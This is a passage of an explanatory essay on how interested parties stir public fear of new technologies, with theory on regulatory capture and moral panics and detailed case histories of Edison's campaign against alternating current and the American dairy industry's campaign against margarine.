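# Fear campaigns about technology and the interests behind them

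## Who gains when the public fears a technology

Companies, governments, religious leaders and newspapers have all tried to make people afraid of a technology, and many of them stood to gain from being believed. In the United States in the 1880s, dairy farmers pressed for laws against margarine, and Thomas Edison, whose companies sold direct current, told the public that a rival's alternating current would kill. In the 2020s, the leading developers of artificial intelligence warn that their own products might one day cause mass death or permanently escape human control. Their critics answer that such warnings advertise the product and invite rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow. Whether the critics are right depends partly on facts about those companies and partly on the older question of what a speaker's interest in a claim shows about whether it is true.

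A *vested interest* is a stake in money, power, status or belief that speakers gain or protect if they persuade their audience. Belief counts because a preacher or activist who has built a life around a doctrine loses something when followers drop it, even if no money changes hands. A *fear campaign* is an organised effort to make the public or officials more afraid of a technology, whether or not the danger is real. The campaign against cigarettes therefore counts as a fear campaign, even though cigarettes do kill people.

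Public fear of a technology can benefit several groups. A company can gain when fear leads customers to avoid a rival's product or a legislature to tax it. Fear can also help pass a law or secure a budget for an agency that promises protection. Newspapers can use it to hold an audience, and preachers can use it to keep a following. It can also make a product look powerful, because calling a machine dangerous implies that it works. Critics say this is one of the ways AI companies benefit from fear.

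### Rivals and rules

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of how businesses profit from government rules. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. Firms may want cash from the state, but because newcomers soon arrive to share it, firms often prefer barriers to new rivals, fixed prices, or measures against substitutes for what they sell. In Stigler's example, butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Economists use the term *regulatory capture* for the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

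Stigler's worked example is the truck, then a new technology. In the 1920s better engines and roads let trucks compete with the railways for freight between cities, and by the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. The railways' influence was clear in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck that served only one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck that served two or more, and so competed with the trains, could carry only 7,000. Stigler then compared weight limits across the states. They were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (trucks competed poorly over long distances) and where more of the roads had a good surface. For four-wheel trucks these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. Because heavy trucks do damage weak roads, the public had an honest reason to support the same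 limits that served the railways, and a legislator could vote for them for either reason.

Later economists have qualified the claim. An essay in ProMarket, written fifty years after Stigler's article, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, and Stigler himself admitted exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's less absolute version, in which a rule may do good on balance and still favour big firms. For example, American law requires drug makers to prove that a new drug is safe and effective. Large established companies can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators, but that does not mean untested drugs are safe.

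Stigler explains why a firm would want a rule, but says little about why it would want a frightened public. The economic historian Joel Mokyr supplies the connection. Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, treats a society's decision to adopt or reject a new technique as a mixture of procedures:

$$G = \alpha G_M + \beta G_D + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,G_V$$

Here $G_M$ is the market, $G_D$ is some body with the power to decide (a parliament, a court, a panel of experts, even a mob or a dictator) and $G_V$ is a popular vote. The weights α and β are the shares of decisions that fall to the market and to the deciding body. People who will be hurt by a new technique and are losing in the market have a strong reason to reduce α, because they may still win elsewhere. Mokyr observes that doubts about public health and safety almost always reduce it. Because those who must decide often don't understand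 the technical questions, the competing sides call on experts but also appeal to fear, religion and national feeling. Mokyr thinks such resistance is usually rational for the people who mount it and sometimes gives a society useful stability.

A firm that openly asks for protection from a rival makes a poor impression, so it helps to have an ally with more respectable motives. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, named this kind of alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. The idea grew out of Yandle's earlier work reviewing proposed regulations for the government, when some of the companies subject to costly rules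 turned out to fear that economists would get rid of the rules. Yandle thought that the most successful schemes of this kind form around a widespread public concern, such as drinking. The bootleggers' support is therefore no evidence that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol.

### Panics and the people who feed them

Politicians, charities and the police have no rival product to suppress, and sociologists are better guides to what they gain. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda wrote an influential account of *moral panics*, short periods in which public concern about a group or behaviour far exceeds the harm. In *Moral Panic Analysis*, Critcher (2008) describes the three explanations they considered. The first is that a panic grows from anxieties ordinary people already have. The second is that an elite engineers it, knowingly exaggerating one problem to distract attention from others that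 it cannot or will not solve. The third, interest-group theory, is that groups in the middle ranks of power and status drive the panic, including professional associations, the police and religious groups. Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought elites played a marginal role and attributed the most effective panics to popular feeling combined with middle-class agitation.

One example is the alarm over drugs in the United States. *The American Drug Panic of the 1980s* (Goode and Ben-Yehuda, 1994) reports that 64 per cent of respondents to one poll in September 1989 named drugs as the country's most important problem, but only 10 per cent did eleven months later. The alarm gave candidates in the 1986 elections an issue, and it may have softened the image of the First Lady, Nancy Reagan, whom the press had portrayed as cold. The president's drug office had a staff of 146 under George Bush, but by 1993,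 under Bill Clinton, it had shrunk to 24.

Yet the panic that served these interests was partly based on a real danger. Casual drug use fell through the 1980s, but heavy cocaine use rose, and lethal cocaine overdoses increased about sixfold between 1979 and 1985 in the hospitals that researchers tracked. The campaigners made almost no use of those figures. Instead, William Bennett, the head of the federal drug office, claimed that 375,000 "crack babies" were being born, one birth in ten, and the press described a lost generation damaged in the womb by their mothers' cocaine use. Later research that accounted for the mothers' drinking, smoking and poor medical care suggested that the syndrome was most likely a myth.

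Interests may explain when a panic breaks out better than they explain what it is about. In *The Sociology of Moral Panics*, Ben-Yehuda (1986) attributes the timing of a drug panic in Israel in May 1982 to interests, and its focus on drugs to morality. However, a panic is by definition disproportionate, so nobody can show that a fear is a panic without first measuring the danger by some other means.

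People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how this habit, combined with social influence, can make a single risk fill public discussion. Some people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, and others profess it to avoid disapproval. As more people express the belief, the danger becomes easier to recall and doubters go quiet. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an *availability cascade* and the people who try to start one *availability entrepreneurs*. They find such people in business and government as well as in protest groups.

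One example is the belief that suicides rise at Christmas. The American suicide rate is not unusually high between Thanksgiving and New Year, but suicide hotlines raise money especially well then because the tax year is about to end, and reporters who get their information from the hotlines may not check it. The people who run the hotlines have honourable aims, and Kuran and Sunstein allow that the money may well prevent more deaths than the publicity causes. They also judge that many availability entrepreneurs, perhaps most, more or less believe their own warnings. They give no count to support this, but they describe a plausible mechanism. An anti-nuclear activist whose friends all oppose nuclear power constantly hears about its dangers.

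The same pressures can hide a serious danger if the people who worry about it would rather keep quiet than look like fanatics. In *Availability Cascades*, the investor Marc Andreessen, writing as pmarca, accepts that people therefore can't judge how important a topic is from the size of a cascade or the absence of one.

### What opponents stand to lose

Money is the easiest interest to document, but not always the strongest. Calestous Juma of the Harvard Kennedy School spent sixteen years on a history of resistance to new technologies, published in 2016 under the same title as Mokyr's paper. In *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, Juma told Spooner that people oppose a technology to avoid losing income, identity, worldview or power, not because it is new or because they are ignorant. *Why important innovations stall; understanding obstacles to change is key to future* (2016),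 a Harvard release about the book, reports that opponents of coffee in England, France and Germany said it caused sterility, and that Swedes called the early telephone the "Devil's Instrument".

Juma also told Spooner that perceptions, not evidence, drive resistance. This is too strong as a general rule, and the Harvard release acknowledges legitimate health and environmental concerns. Many of the examples, such as coffee, tractors and refrigeration, are things that most people came to accept, so they cannot show how often people's fears were justified.

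### Four claims that people run together

Someone who accuses a speaker of fear-mongering may mean any of the following, and often means all of them at once:

1. The speaker gains if people believe the warning.
2. The speaker does not believe it.
3. The danger does not exist, or is trivial.
4. The remedy that the speaker proposes is a bad one.

A person can gain from a warning that is true, sincere and useful. Suppose the owner of a diesel ferry warns the harbour authority that the batteries in a rival's new electric boats can catch fire, and asks it to require fireproof battery compartments. Even if the batteries do catch fire, she believes it, and the compartments are cheap and work, she will still sell more tickets while the rival's boats are in the yard having them fitted.

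A clerk could read the same warning aloud at the hearing because his job requires it, while thinking it nonsense and earning the same pay whatever the authority decides. He would be insincere, but he would have nothing to gain from persuading anyone. The batteries would still burn, and the compartments would still be a good idea.

The warning could also come from the harbour's engineer, who has no stake in either company and has misread a test in good faith. The batteries are safe, but the compartments happen to keep salt water off the cells and soon save more than they cost, so the false alarm still leads to a sensible rule. If the engineer instead reads the test correctly but asks for a ban on electric boats, and passengers go back to old diesel boats that sink more often, only the remedy is wrong.

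Suppose, finally, that the rival's lawyer answers the ferry owner only with "she would say that." The lawyer has committed the *genetic fallacy*, the error of judging a claim true or false solely by where it came from. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in the handbook *Bad Arguments*, classes it as a fallacy of relevance, because the origin of a claim may have no bearing on its truth. The rival has an interest too, in calling the batteries safe, and if an interest were enough to make a claim false, the batteries would be both safe and unsafe. It is also a mistake to accept a claim solely because its source has no stake in it, since the engineer had none and the test was still misread.

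The origin of a claim is sometimes relevant, however. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* defines the fallacy to cover only criticisms that have no bearing on the claim, and a speaker's interest sometimes does have a bearing. If the ferry owner shows the authority an independent laboratory's film of a burning battery, her interest doesn't change what the film shows, though it is a reason to ask whether other tests went differently. If she offers only her word, the authority is relying on her honesty and judgement, and her interest bears on both. A careful listener then trusts the warning less, but doesn't conclude that the batteries are safe. How much less depends on how likely she would be to give the same warning if it were false.

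### The choice of cases

The cases run from 1886 to 2026. In each, documents show what the speaker stood to gain, so there is no need to infer it from the message. The older cases come first because, in all of them, enough evidence has since come in to judge, at least largely, whether the feared thing was dangerous. That is not yet true of AI. The speakers include Edison's company, the dairy trade, the press in its dealings with radio, American politicians and officials who warned of a Soviet lead in missiles, and religious leaders who told parents in Nigeria to refuse a vaccine. The makers of leaded petrol are included as a contrast, because they had a fortune at stake and told the public that there was nothing to fear.

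Choosing cases in this way favors warnings that proved false. An interest is usually well documented because somebody investigated it, and people are more likely to investigate a warning that went wrong than one that proved sound. The cases can therefore show how speakers with a stake in a technology frighten or soothe an audience, but not what share of such speakers' warnings are false.

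## Edison's campaign against alternating current, 1888 to 1890

Between 1888 and 1890, Thomas Edison's lighting company and an engineer it quietly supported tried to persuade Americans that a rival's alternating current was too deadly for their streets and homes. Many of the campaigners' private letters survive and can be compared with their public statements. They were right that alternating current could kill, but the remedy they proposed would have severely weakened it as a competitor.

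### Why Edison's company was losing

Edison's first New York power station, which opened in 1882, sent out direct current, which flows steadily in one direction, at about 110 volts. Such a low voltage was fairly safe to handle but expensive to carry over any distance. The power a wire delivers is the voltage multiplied by the current, while the wire wastes power as heat in proportion to the square of the current. If a wire of resistance $R$ carries power $P$ at voltage $V$, the current $I$ is $P/V$ and the loss is

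$$P_{\text{lost}} = I^2R = \left(\frac{P}{V}\right)^2 R$$

Going from 110 to 1,000 volts therefore cuts the loss in the same wire by a factor of about 83, or lets a company use about one eighty-third of the copper for the same loss. At 110 volts, Edison's stations could supply only customers within about a mile. In 1883 he introduced a three-wire system that needed less copper, but covering long distances was still prohibitively expensive, according to Hughes's *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (1958).

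A thousand volts is too high for a reading lamp, so a high-voltage system needs a way to lower the voltage. A transformer does this with two coils of wire around an iron core. Current in the first coil magnetises the core, and any change in the magnetism drives a current in the second. If the second coil has a twentieth as many turns as the first, it delivers a twentieth of the voltage. A steady current doesn't change the magnetism, so a transformer needs alternating current, which keeps reversing direction.

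George Westinghouse, a Pittsburgh industrialist, began selling an alternating-current system in 1886. It ran at 1,000 volts in the street and 50 volts or less in the house, according to his letter to the *New York Evening Post* in December 1888. By the end of 1887 he had 68 power stations, while Edison had 121. The price of copper was rising, Edison's salesmen were losing contracts, and Edward Johnson, the president of the Edison company, warned that a company that sold only direct current could not do business in small towns. Westinghouse said his company took orders for 48,000 lamps in October 1888, more than the 44,000 that Edison's company had reported for a whole year.

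### A pamphlet, three deaths and a letter

The Edison company opened its public attack in February 1888 with an 84-page pamphlet, *A Warning from the Edison Electric Light Company*, which it sent to newspapers and to its competitors' customers. The pamphlet's main threat was that buyers of rival equipment might lose a patent suit. The company also praised the safety of direct current and reprinted newspaper stories of people killed by alternating current.

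In the spring of 1888, electric wires killed several people in Manhattan. Unlike Chicago and most European cities, New York let companies hang their wires overhead. High-voltage lighting circuits ran among telegraph and telephone lines, many of them abandoned. On 15 April a boy named Streiffer touched a dangling telegraph wire on East Broadway and died at once. A Mr Witte died on the Bowery soon afterwards, and William Murray died on Broadway on 11 May.

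Harold P. Brown attacked alternating current in a letter to the *Evening Post* dated 5 June 1888. Brown was a largely self-taught electrical engineer who had worked for years on arc lights, street lamps that companies ran in long strings at high voltage. He had no known connection with Edison at the time. He called alternating current "damnable" and declared that companies used it only to save money on copper, making the public risk sudden death for a slightly larger dividend. He wanted the city to forbid it, and his proposed rules would have capped it at 300 volts.

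The deaths did not support that demand very well. Brown thought it almost certain that overloaded arc-light circuits had killed Streiffer and Witte, and he blamed most arc-light deaths on what he called pulsating current, which surges but does not reverse. Yet he did not want to ban it. He thought better insulation, automatic cut-offs and a limit of fifty lamps on a circuit would make it fairly safe. An arc lamp took about 50 volts, so fifty in series needed about 2,500 volts, more than eight times what he would allow for alternating current.

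Edison gave a reason for treating arc lighting and alternating current differently. Arc circuits mostly stayed in the street, whereas alternating-current wires led to every house, and only a thin layer of cotton or silk inside the transformer kept the street voltage out. Elihu Thomson, the chief inventor of the rival Thomson-Houston company, had the same worry but treated it as a fault that an engineer could fix, and he held back from selling alternating-current systems until he had a protective device for the transformer.

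A cap of 300 volts would have removed most of the new system's advantage. In a later circular, Brown estimated that the companies would have to add about twice as much wire as they already had. But by the formula above, a company that dropped from 1,000 volts to 300 would need about eleven times as much copper to keep its losses the same over the same distance.

### Dogs, calves and a horse

Other engineers told the city's Board of Electrical Control that Brown had no evidence, and some produced electricians who had survived shocks of up to 1,000 volts. Brown then set out to gather evidence. In a circular issued in December 1888, he recalled going to Edison, whom he had never met, to borrow instruments, and being surprised when Edison offered him a private laboratory. Arthur Kennelly, Edison's electrical assistant, also helped him.

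On 30 July 1888, before an audience at Columbia College, Brown gave a caged dog a series of direct-current shocks of up to 1,000 volts, which it survived. Some of the audience shouted for him to stop or walked out. He then killed the dog with 330 volts of alternating current. Critics objected that the earlier shocks had probably weakened the animal, so four days later he killed three more dogs with 300 volts of alternating current alone. This answered the objection, but 300 volts was also the limit he was proposing as safe. In the December circular, he defended the limit by arguing that at 300 volts too little current would leak to the ground to kill a person who touched one wire, so a victim would have to grasp both.

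Brown also had a political purpose for the demonstration. In a letter to Kennelly on 4 August, he was certain that it would get a 300-volt law through the legislature that autumn. He added that, since nobody from the alternating-current companies had come, it was just as well that no "Edison man" had been there either. He asked Kennelly to leave a borrowed voltmeter with the college and send the bill to Frank Hastings, the secretary and treasurer of Edison's company.

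New York had replaced hanging with electrocution in June 1888 without specifying the type of current, and the Medico-Legal Society, a group of doctors and lawyers, was working out the details. The chairman of its committee, Frederick Peterson, had assisted Brown at Columbia. When some members objected that the dogs weighed less than a man, Hastings wrote to Kennelly to arrange the killing of a horse at Edison's laboratory.

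In the experiment on 5 December, Brown killed several calves and a lame horse with alternating current while reporters, committee members and Edison watched. Kennelly's figures for the calves show 830 volts before he closed the circuit and a steady 770 or 750 afterwards. A week later the society recommended alternating current for executions.

Westinghouse fairly objected that Brown had placed the electrodes to send the current through the brain and spinal cord, and that he had used large, wet contacts, which lower the body's resistance and so increase the current at a given voltage. In an accident, people usually touch a wire with a hand. The objection about placement doesn't apply to the horse, because Kennelly recorded that the electrodes would not stay on its head and that they had used its legs instead. A more basic flaw was that Brown gave none of the large animals direct current. The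 tests showed that about 750 volts of alternating current could kill a calf, but not whether direct current would have killed it too.

The choice of current for executions had become part of a sales campaign. The day after the experiment, Brown told Kennelly that the state would undoubtedly adopt alternating current for executions, which would make his fight against its use in house lighting "a much easier one".

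### The executioner's current

Westinghouse's letter, published in the newspapers as a paid advertisement, also charged that Brown was working in the interest and pay of the Edison company. Brown replied in the *New York Times* on 18 December and emphatically denied ever working for Edison or any Edison company. He then challenged Westinghouse to a duel in which Brown would take direct current through his body while Westinghouse took alternating current. Westinghouse did not accept.

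The December circular called alternating current the "executioner's current" and asked public-spirited men to help keep it out of homes and streets. In January 1889, Hastings reported to Edison that the circular had gone to mayors, city officials, insurance men and leading businessmen in every American town of more than 5,000 people. Each mail delivery now brought Brown a pile of letters asking for advice, and some mayors invited him to inspect their local plants. A 61-page booklet on the animal tests followed that spring. Hughes notes that it named no sponsor but must have been expensive to produce.

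In March the superintendent of prisons asked Brown to supply the equipment for the first executions. Brown wanted Westinghouse machines, and Edison's company and Thomson-Houston helped him get them. Thomson-Houston sold alternating-current equipment itself but did not want its own name associated with the death penalty. It gave some Westinghouse customers new generators in exchange for their old ones, which Brown passed on to the state. Edison's company and Thomson-Houston were already considering the merger they completed in 1892.

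The public learned of this on 25 August 1889, when the *New York Sun* printed 45 letters stolen from Brown's desk. In one, dated 27 March, Brown asked Edison to approve $5,000 to obtain the dynamos and publicly test Westinghouse's efficiency claims. Thomson-Houston would "apparently" be doing it. He promised that the scheme would help him get overhead alternating-current circuits shut off throughout the state and would "head off investors". In another letter, Hastings asked Brown to send a pamphlet to each of the Missouri state officers on a list. Edison had supplied a testimonial for Brown to show to the mayor of Scranton, Pennsylvania, where Brown was urging a 300-volt ordinance. At Edison's request, Kennelly had suggested an argument for Brown's coming court testimony.

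The published letters were almost certainly genuine. Hughes points out that Brown offered a $500 reward to catch the thief, which he is unlikely to have done if they were forged. The Edison laboratory's letterbook also contains Kennelly's copy of one of them. Brown's denial of December 1888 may have been true in the narrow sense that he was not on the payroll, but it was misleading because Edison's people had lent him a laboratory and an assistant and paid for at least some of the apparatus.

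Brown continued his campaign after he was exposed, and within weeks another death restored his reputation. On 11 October 1889, John Feeks, a telegraph lineman, was above a busy Manhattan street when he touched a wire that had come into contact with a high-voltage line several blocks away. His body hung smouldering in the wires for most of an hour while thousands watched. Reporters were soon following Brown around the city as he measured leaking current.

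Edison joined the campaign under his own name that November. In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, an article in the *North American Review*, he wrote that he would like to prohibit alternating current entirely. He argued that burying the wires would only move the deaths into manholes, houses and shops, because no insulation could hold such currents for long. In February 1890 he appeared before a committee of the Virginia legislature, which was considering a bill to restrict high voltages. According to Hughes, the bill's opponents pointed out that only two of the fourteen Virginia towns with electricity used the Edison system. The bill failed, as did a similar effort in Ohio.

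When William Kemmler appealed his death sentence for murdering his common-law wife, Edison assured the court that 1,000 volts of alternating current would easily kill any man. New York executed Kemmler with a Westinghouse dynamo on 6 August 1890. He was still breathing after the first shock, and the executioners had to repeat it.

### Counting the dead

In the autumn of 1888 Brown claimed that Westinghouse systems had killed 30 people. Westinghouse disputed this in a trade journal, the *Electrical Engineer*, which investigated the cases and could attribute at most two of them to Westinghouse installations. Hughes writes instead that Westinghouse's own agents investigated the cases and found only one death that alternating current might have caused.

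Even a count of two deaths may have been too low by the following spring. In April 1889 Brown wrote to Westinghouse that one of the company's electricians had publicly admitted knowing of at least three men killed by its current. Each of these counts came from or through someone with a side in the dispute, but nobody who checked found anywhere near 30 deaths.

Brown's private records are more useful than his public total. In October 1889 he sent Edison a list of eighteen deaths from electric lighting that people had reported to him since the start of July. He attributed ten of them to alternating current and named Westinghouse's system in only one. Most of the others involved arc-light circuits, and one victim was a child who touched a wire hanging over a street-railway line. His yearly totals for all kinds of electric lighting rose from 10 in 1886 to 42 in 1888. He blamed the arrival of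 alternating current, but electric lighting of every kind was spreading, so the totals alone can't show which current was responsible.

### A real danger and a bad remedy

Edison and Brown were right about the physiology. A shock kills mainly through ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers and stops pumping blood. *Electrical Injury and Wandering Atrial Pacemaker* lists the effects of alternating current at 60 cycles a second, the American mains frequency. A person can barely feel 1 milliampere (a thousandth of an ampere), 20 milliamperes can paralyse the breathing muscles, and 100 is enough to cause fibrillation.

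Alternating current also makes it hard to let go of a live object. Most adults can do so below 6 milliamperes, but at 22 milliamperes more than 99 per cent cannot, according to *Conduction of Electrical Current to and Through the Human Body*. Direct current has no such threshold because it causes violent contractions only when it starts and stops, as *Computational models for contact current dosimetry at frequencies below 1 MHz* explains. Direct current tends to throw the victim clear, and *Electrical safety in a hospital setting* calls alternating current far more dangerous. Edison's article also cited outside support from the French scientist d'Arsonval, who had killed animals with alternating current at just over 120 volts but had found that direct current at 420 volts killed only after repeated interruptions.

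The difference in danger between alternating and direct current matters less at the voltages that ran over Manhattan's streets. According to *Electrical Injury-Induced Complete Atrioventricular Block*, either kind of current is likely to stop the heart outright above 1,000 volts, so the wires would have been deadly with both.

Some of the people selling alternating current were less honest about the danger than Edison was. Westinghouse claimed that it was less dangerous than direct current and that street voltage could not possibly enter a house. The National Electric Light Association, an industry body, resolved that neither current was dangerous. When lighting companies told the mayor of New York that their lines were perfectly safe, he replied that the city heard from the coroner about the people who touched them.

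Still, none of this justified a near-ban on alternating current. Brown and Edison compared the two currents at the same voltage, but customers received 50 volts or less at the lamp from Westinghouse's system and 110 volts or more from Edison's. The high voltage in Westinghouse's system was in the street mains and the transformer, where engineers could put barriers between it and the public. For many small towns, the alternative to alternating current was gas, which also carried risks. Westinghouse counted 87 deaths from streetcars and gas lighting in one year, against 5 accidental electrocutions.

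Safety measures worked well enough. After Feeks's death, New York enforced its law on burying wires, and once the courts allowed it, in December 1889, the city cut down overhead lines, leaving many streets dark for the rest of the winter. Engineers improved the insulation and added lightning arresters, switches that cut off a surge, and protective devices on transformers. Reliable earthing and automatic cut-offs in the home came later. A cut-off needs to act quickly because a shorter shock takes more current to cause fibrillation. In animal experiments, the current needed varied inversely with the square root of the length of the shock, so ending a one-second shock after a twenty-fifth of a second raises the current needed about fivefold.

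Alternating current can still kill at household voltage, but Edison was wrong to predict that burying the wires would only move the deaths indoors. By 1917, according to Hughes, more than 95 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States was alternating current.

### What Edison believed

Editors at the Thomas A. Edison Papers, a Rutgers University project that has published much of his correspondence, think Edison's motives were mixed and that some were plainly self-serving. But they also credit him with the principled beliefs that a reversing current does more damage to living cells than a steady one and that high voltage of any kind did not belong in wires through public streets. They add that he and his company, while playing on public fear, supported city oversight of utilities, which were then almost unregulated.

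There is good evidence that Edison believed his warnings. In November 1886, more than a year before the pamphlet, he told Johnson in a private letter that Westinghouse was certain to kill a customer within six months of installing a system of any size. Edison's company had also bought the patents for a complete alternating-current system, and he wrote in his 1889 article that its minute-book recorded his protest against the purchase. He could have sold alternating current himself, and his resistance to doing so is hard to explain if he thought the danger was a fiction, though he also thought the system was unreliable and would save little. An accusation of fear-mongering can contain four claims, and two of them hold against Edison, that he stood to gain and that his remedy was a bad one.

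It is less clear how far Edison joined in the scheme over the electric chair. The Thomas A. Edison Papers editors conclude that his lighting companies played a crucial part in getting the Westinghouse dynamo but that he did not. Yet on 13 May 1889 Brown wrote to thank Edison for a note to Johnson, which had enabled Brown to arrange the matter and supply the state with "Westinghouse execution dynamos". The letter, which comes from Edison's own files and not from the *Sun*, suggests that he gave at least some help.

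Edison's company did not oppose alternating current for long. By 1889 its subsidiaries were asking for alternating current to sell, and in October 1890 one of its factories began developing the equipment. Edison had by then lost control of the firm, which merged with Thomson-Houston in 1892 to form General Electric, a large seller of alternating-current machinery. In 1908 Edison reportedly asked the son of William Stanley, the engineer who had built Westinghouse's first system, to tell his father that Edison had been wrong. He probably meant that he had misjudged the technology's prospects, not its dangers.

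## The American dairy industry against margarine

American dairy farmers fought margarine for much longer than Edison's company fought alternating current, and they were more successful. They won a federal tax on margarine that lasted from 1886 to 1950. The dairymen's associations openly stated the commercial purpose of their campaign in material they printed and sent to farmers, whereas Edison's allies discussed theirs in private letters.

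### Butter from beef fat

The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès invented margarine in 1869. T. L. McAlpine's *Oleomargarine and Butterine*, an 1886 pamphlet hostile to margarine, describes Mège-Mouriès's method. He mixed minced beef suet with chopped sheep's stomach, potash and water, and warmed the mixture to 113 degrees Fahrenheit. Pepsin, a digestive enzyme in the stomach, freed the fat from the surrounding tissue. He then pressed the fat to separate a soft oil from the harder part, and churned ten pounds of the oil with four pints of milk, three pints of water and a little annatto, a yellow dye.

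Americans called the product oleomargarine or butterine, and some makers used lard as well as beef fat. It was cheap because slaughterhouses had plenty of fat to sell. In early 1886 it cost about 11½ cents a pound wholesale, while the best creamery butter from Elgin, Illinois, whose board of trade practically set the country's butter prices, had just sold for 27 to 40 cents. Ordinary farm butter cost less than that, and according to McAlpine's pamphlet, imitation butter stopped being profitable once butter fell to 23 cents a pound retail. Within a decade of margarine's arrival in the 1870s, 37 American companies were making it, according to National Geographic.

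### Poison, fraud and ruin

McAlpine's pamphlet collects the campaign's arguments in articles reprinted from the *New York Star*. The most frightening arguments were about disease and dirt. H. C. Howard, an assistant dairy commissioner in Minnesota, wrote that butterine would destroy the digestive organs and rot the teeth. His evidence was a market trader's carving knife, which had turned black after three weeks of cutting butterine. A worker in a New York factory swore that butterine had eaten away one of his fingernails.

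New York's dairy officials circulated a list of about sixty margarine ingredients, including nitric acid, cows' udders and sugar of lead, which is a poison. They had compiled it from all the margarine patents they could find, and the official responsible admitted that no single process used everything on it. Robert Littler, the secretary of a butter, cheese and egg trade association, claimed that people who ate margarine and felt well were taking in poisons in doses too small to notice at first, but that these would end in fatal disease. A pamphlet openly described the evidence on nitric acid as a "weapon" that would be "effectively used" in the coming fight in the New York legislature.

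The second complaint was fraud. Makers dyed margarine yellow and packed it in butter tubs. According to New York's dairy commissioner, they knew shopkeepers would sell it as butter. When the state required them to stamp "oleomargarine" on the package, they used tiny letters. The state then required letters an inch high, so they renamed the product "butterine" and printed "butter" in large letters and "ine" in small ones.

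Finally, the campaigners told farmers that margarine would ruin them. In an address to the dairy farmers of America, the National Dairymen's Protective Association ranked the matter above the tariff and civil service reform, because "it concerns the pockets of every man owning" any part of the country's 18 million milk cows. It urged farmers to elect sympathetic congressmen and to keep agitating until every counterfeit-butter factory in the country had closed. The Association also complained of fraud, but said that "the wrong would be great enough" even if makers sold margarine honestly.

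### A tax instead of a ban

The courts gave the campaigners a reason to emphasise health and fraud. New York banned margarine outright in 1884, but the state's highest court struck the law down as a veiled attempt to protect dairymen from competition, according to Sentient Media, a news outlet critical of animal farming. The legislature tried again in 1885 with a law against margarine made to imitate butter. J. H. Seymour, whom McAlpine's pamphlet quotes at length, thought Congress could pass an act to preserve public health and that supporters would ask for one "probably on this ground".

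The bill that reached the House of Representatives in May 1886 proposed a tax on margarine of 10 cents a pound, plus licence fees. The Congressional Record for 24 May shows that its supporters combined arguments about health, fraud and price. Hopkins of Illinois, who boasted of representing one of the best dairy districts in the country, said that margarine led to insanity and Bright's disease, a kidney disease. He attributed this to gentlemen "of rare scholarship" but named none of them. He also said that farmers did not fear competition from a product sold for what it was. Scott of Pennsylvania, however, wanted a tax "sufficient at least to equalize the difference in the cost" of making the two foods, which would have removed margarine's main advantage even when it was correctly labelled. According to Encyclopedia Dubuque, Price of Wisconsin went further and wanted to destroy the trade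 as he would destroy counterfeiting.

Hammond of Georgia objected that the bill let dairymen keep dyeing pale butter yellow, and that Congress had no business helping "one Yankee to fight another Yankee". Reagan of Texas accepted that Congress could tax margarine to raise money, but not to drive it out of existence, and said he would require labels wherever Congress had the power. Other opponents mocked the bill. The Savannah Morning News's *Fighting by Poking Fun* reported that one proposed a prohibitive tax on incubators in the interest of the great American hen.

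Congress cut the tax to 2 cents a pound, and President Grover Cleveland signed the Oleomargarine Act on 2 August 1886. The act also set annual licence fees of $600 for manufacturers, $480 for wholesalers and $48 for retailers, and required makers to pack margarine in new wooden containers holding at least ten pounds, with a tax stamp (Lee, *I Can't Believe It's Not Oleomargarine*). The flat fees were hardest on small businesses. For a shop that sold 1,000 pounds a year, the licence came to 4.8 cents a pound, more than twice the tax.

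### Ten cents for yellow, a quarter of a cent for white

The margarine trade survived, and in the year to June 1899 makers turned 91 million pounds of ingredients into margarine. The dairy industry was by then concentrating on margarine's colour. By 1900, 32 states, with about four-fifths of the country's population, had banned margarine coloured to look like butter. Congress was considering a new bill to raise the federal tax on coloured margarine to 10 cents a pound and cut the tax on uncoloured margarine to a quarter of a cent, and it adopted those rates in 1902.

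Figures in the Congressional Record (1900) show what this would do to prices. Ingredients cost makers an average of 7.09 cents a pound, packaging half a cent and manufacture at most 1 cent, so margarine cost them about 8.59 cents before tax. They sold it for about 14 cents, including the 2-cent tax. Henry of Connecticut, who was in charge of the bill, said that shoppers who thought they were buying butter often paid 25 cents or more, roughly the price of creamery butter. If makers had kept 12 cents for themselves and passed on the whole tax, a grocer would have faced these prices, in cents per pound:

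| | Tax | Grocer pays | Gap below 25-cent butter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any margarine, 1886 rate | 2 | 14 | 11 |
| Yellow margarine, 1902 rate | 10 | 22 | 3 |
| White margarine, 1902 rate | 0.25 | 12.25 | 12.75 |

The gap had to cover the grocer's own costs and profit, so a grocer who needed more than 3 cents a pound would have had to charge more for yellow margarine than for butter, even if it was labeled honestly. The new rates also took the profit out of buying yellow margarine and selling it as butter. But a grocer who bought white margarine, secretly dyed it and sold it as butter would take in 12.75 cents a pound above the purchase price, up from 11 cents under the old law.

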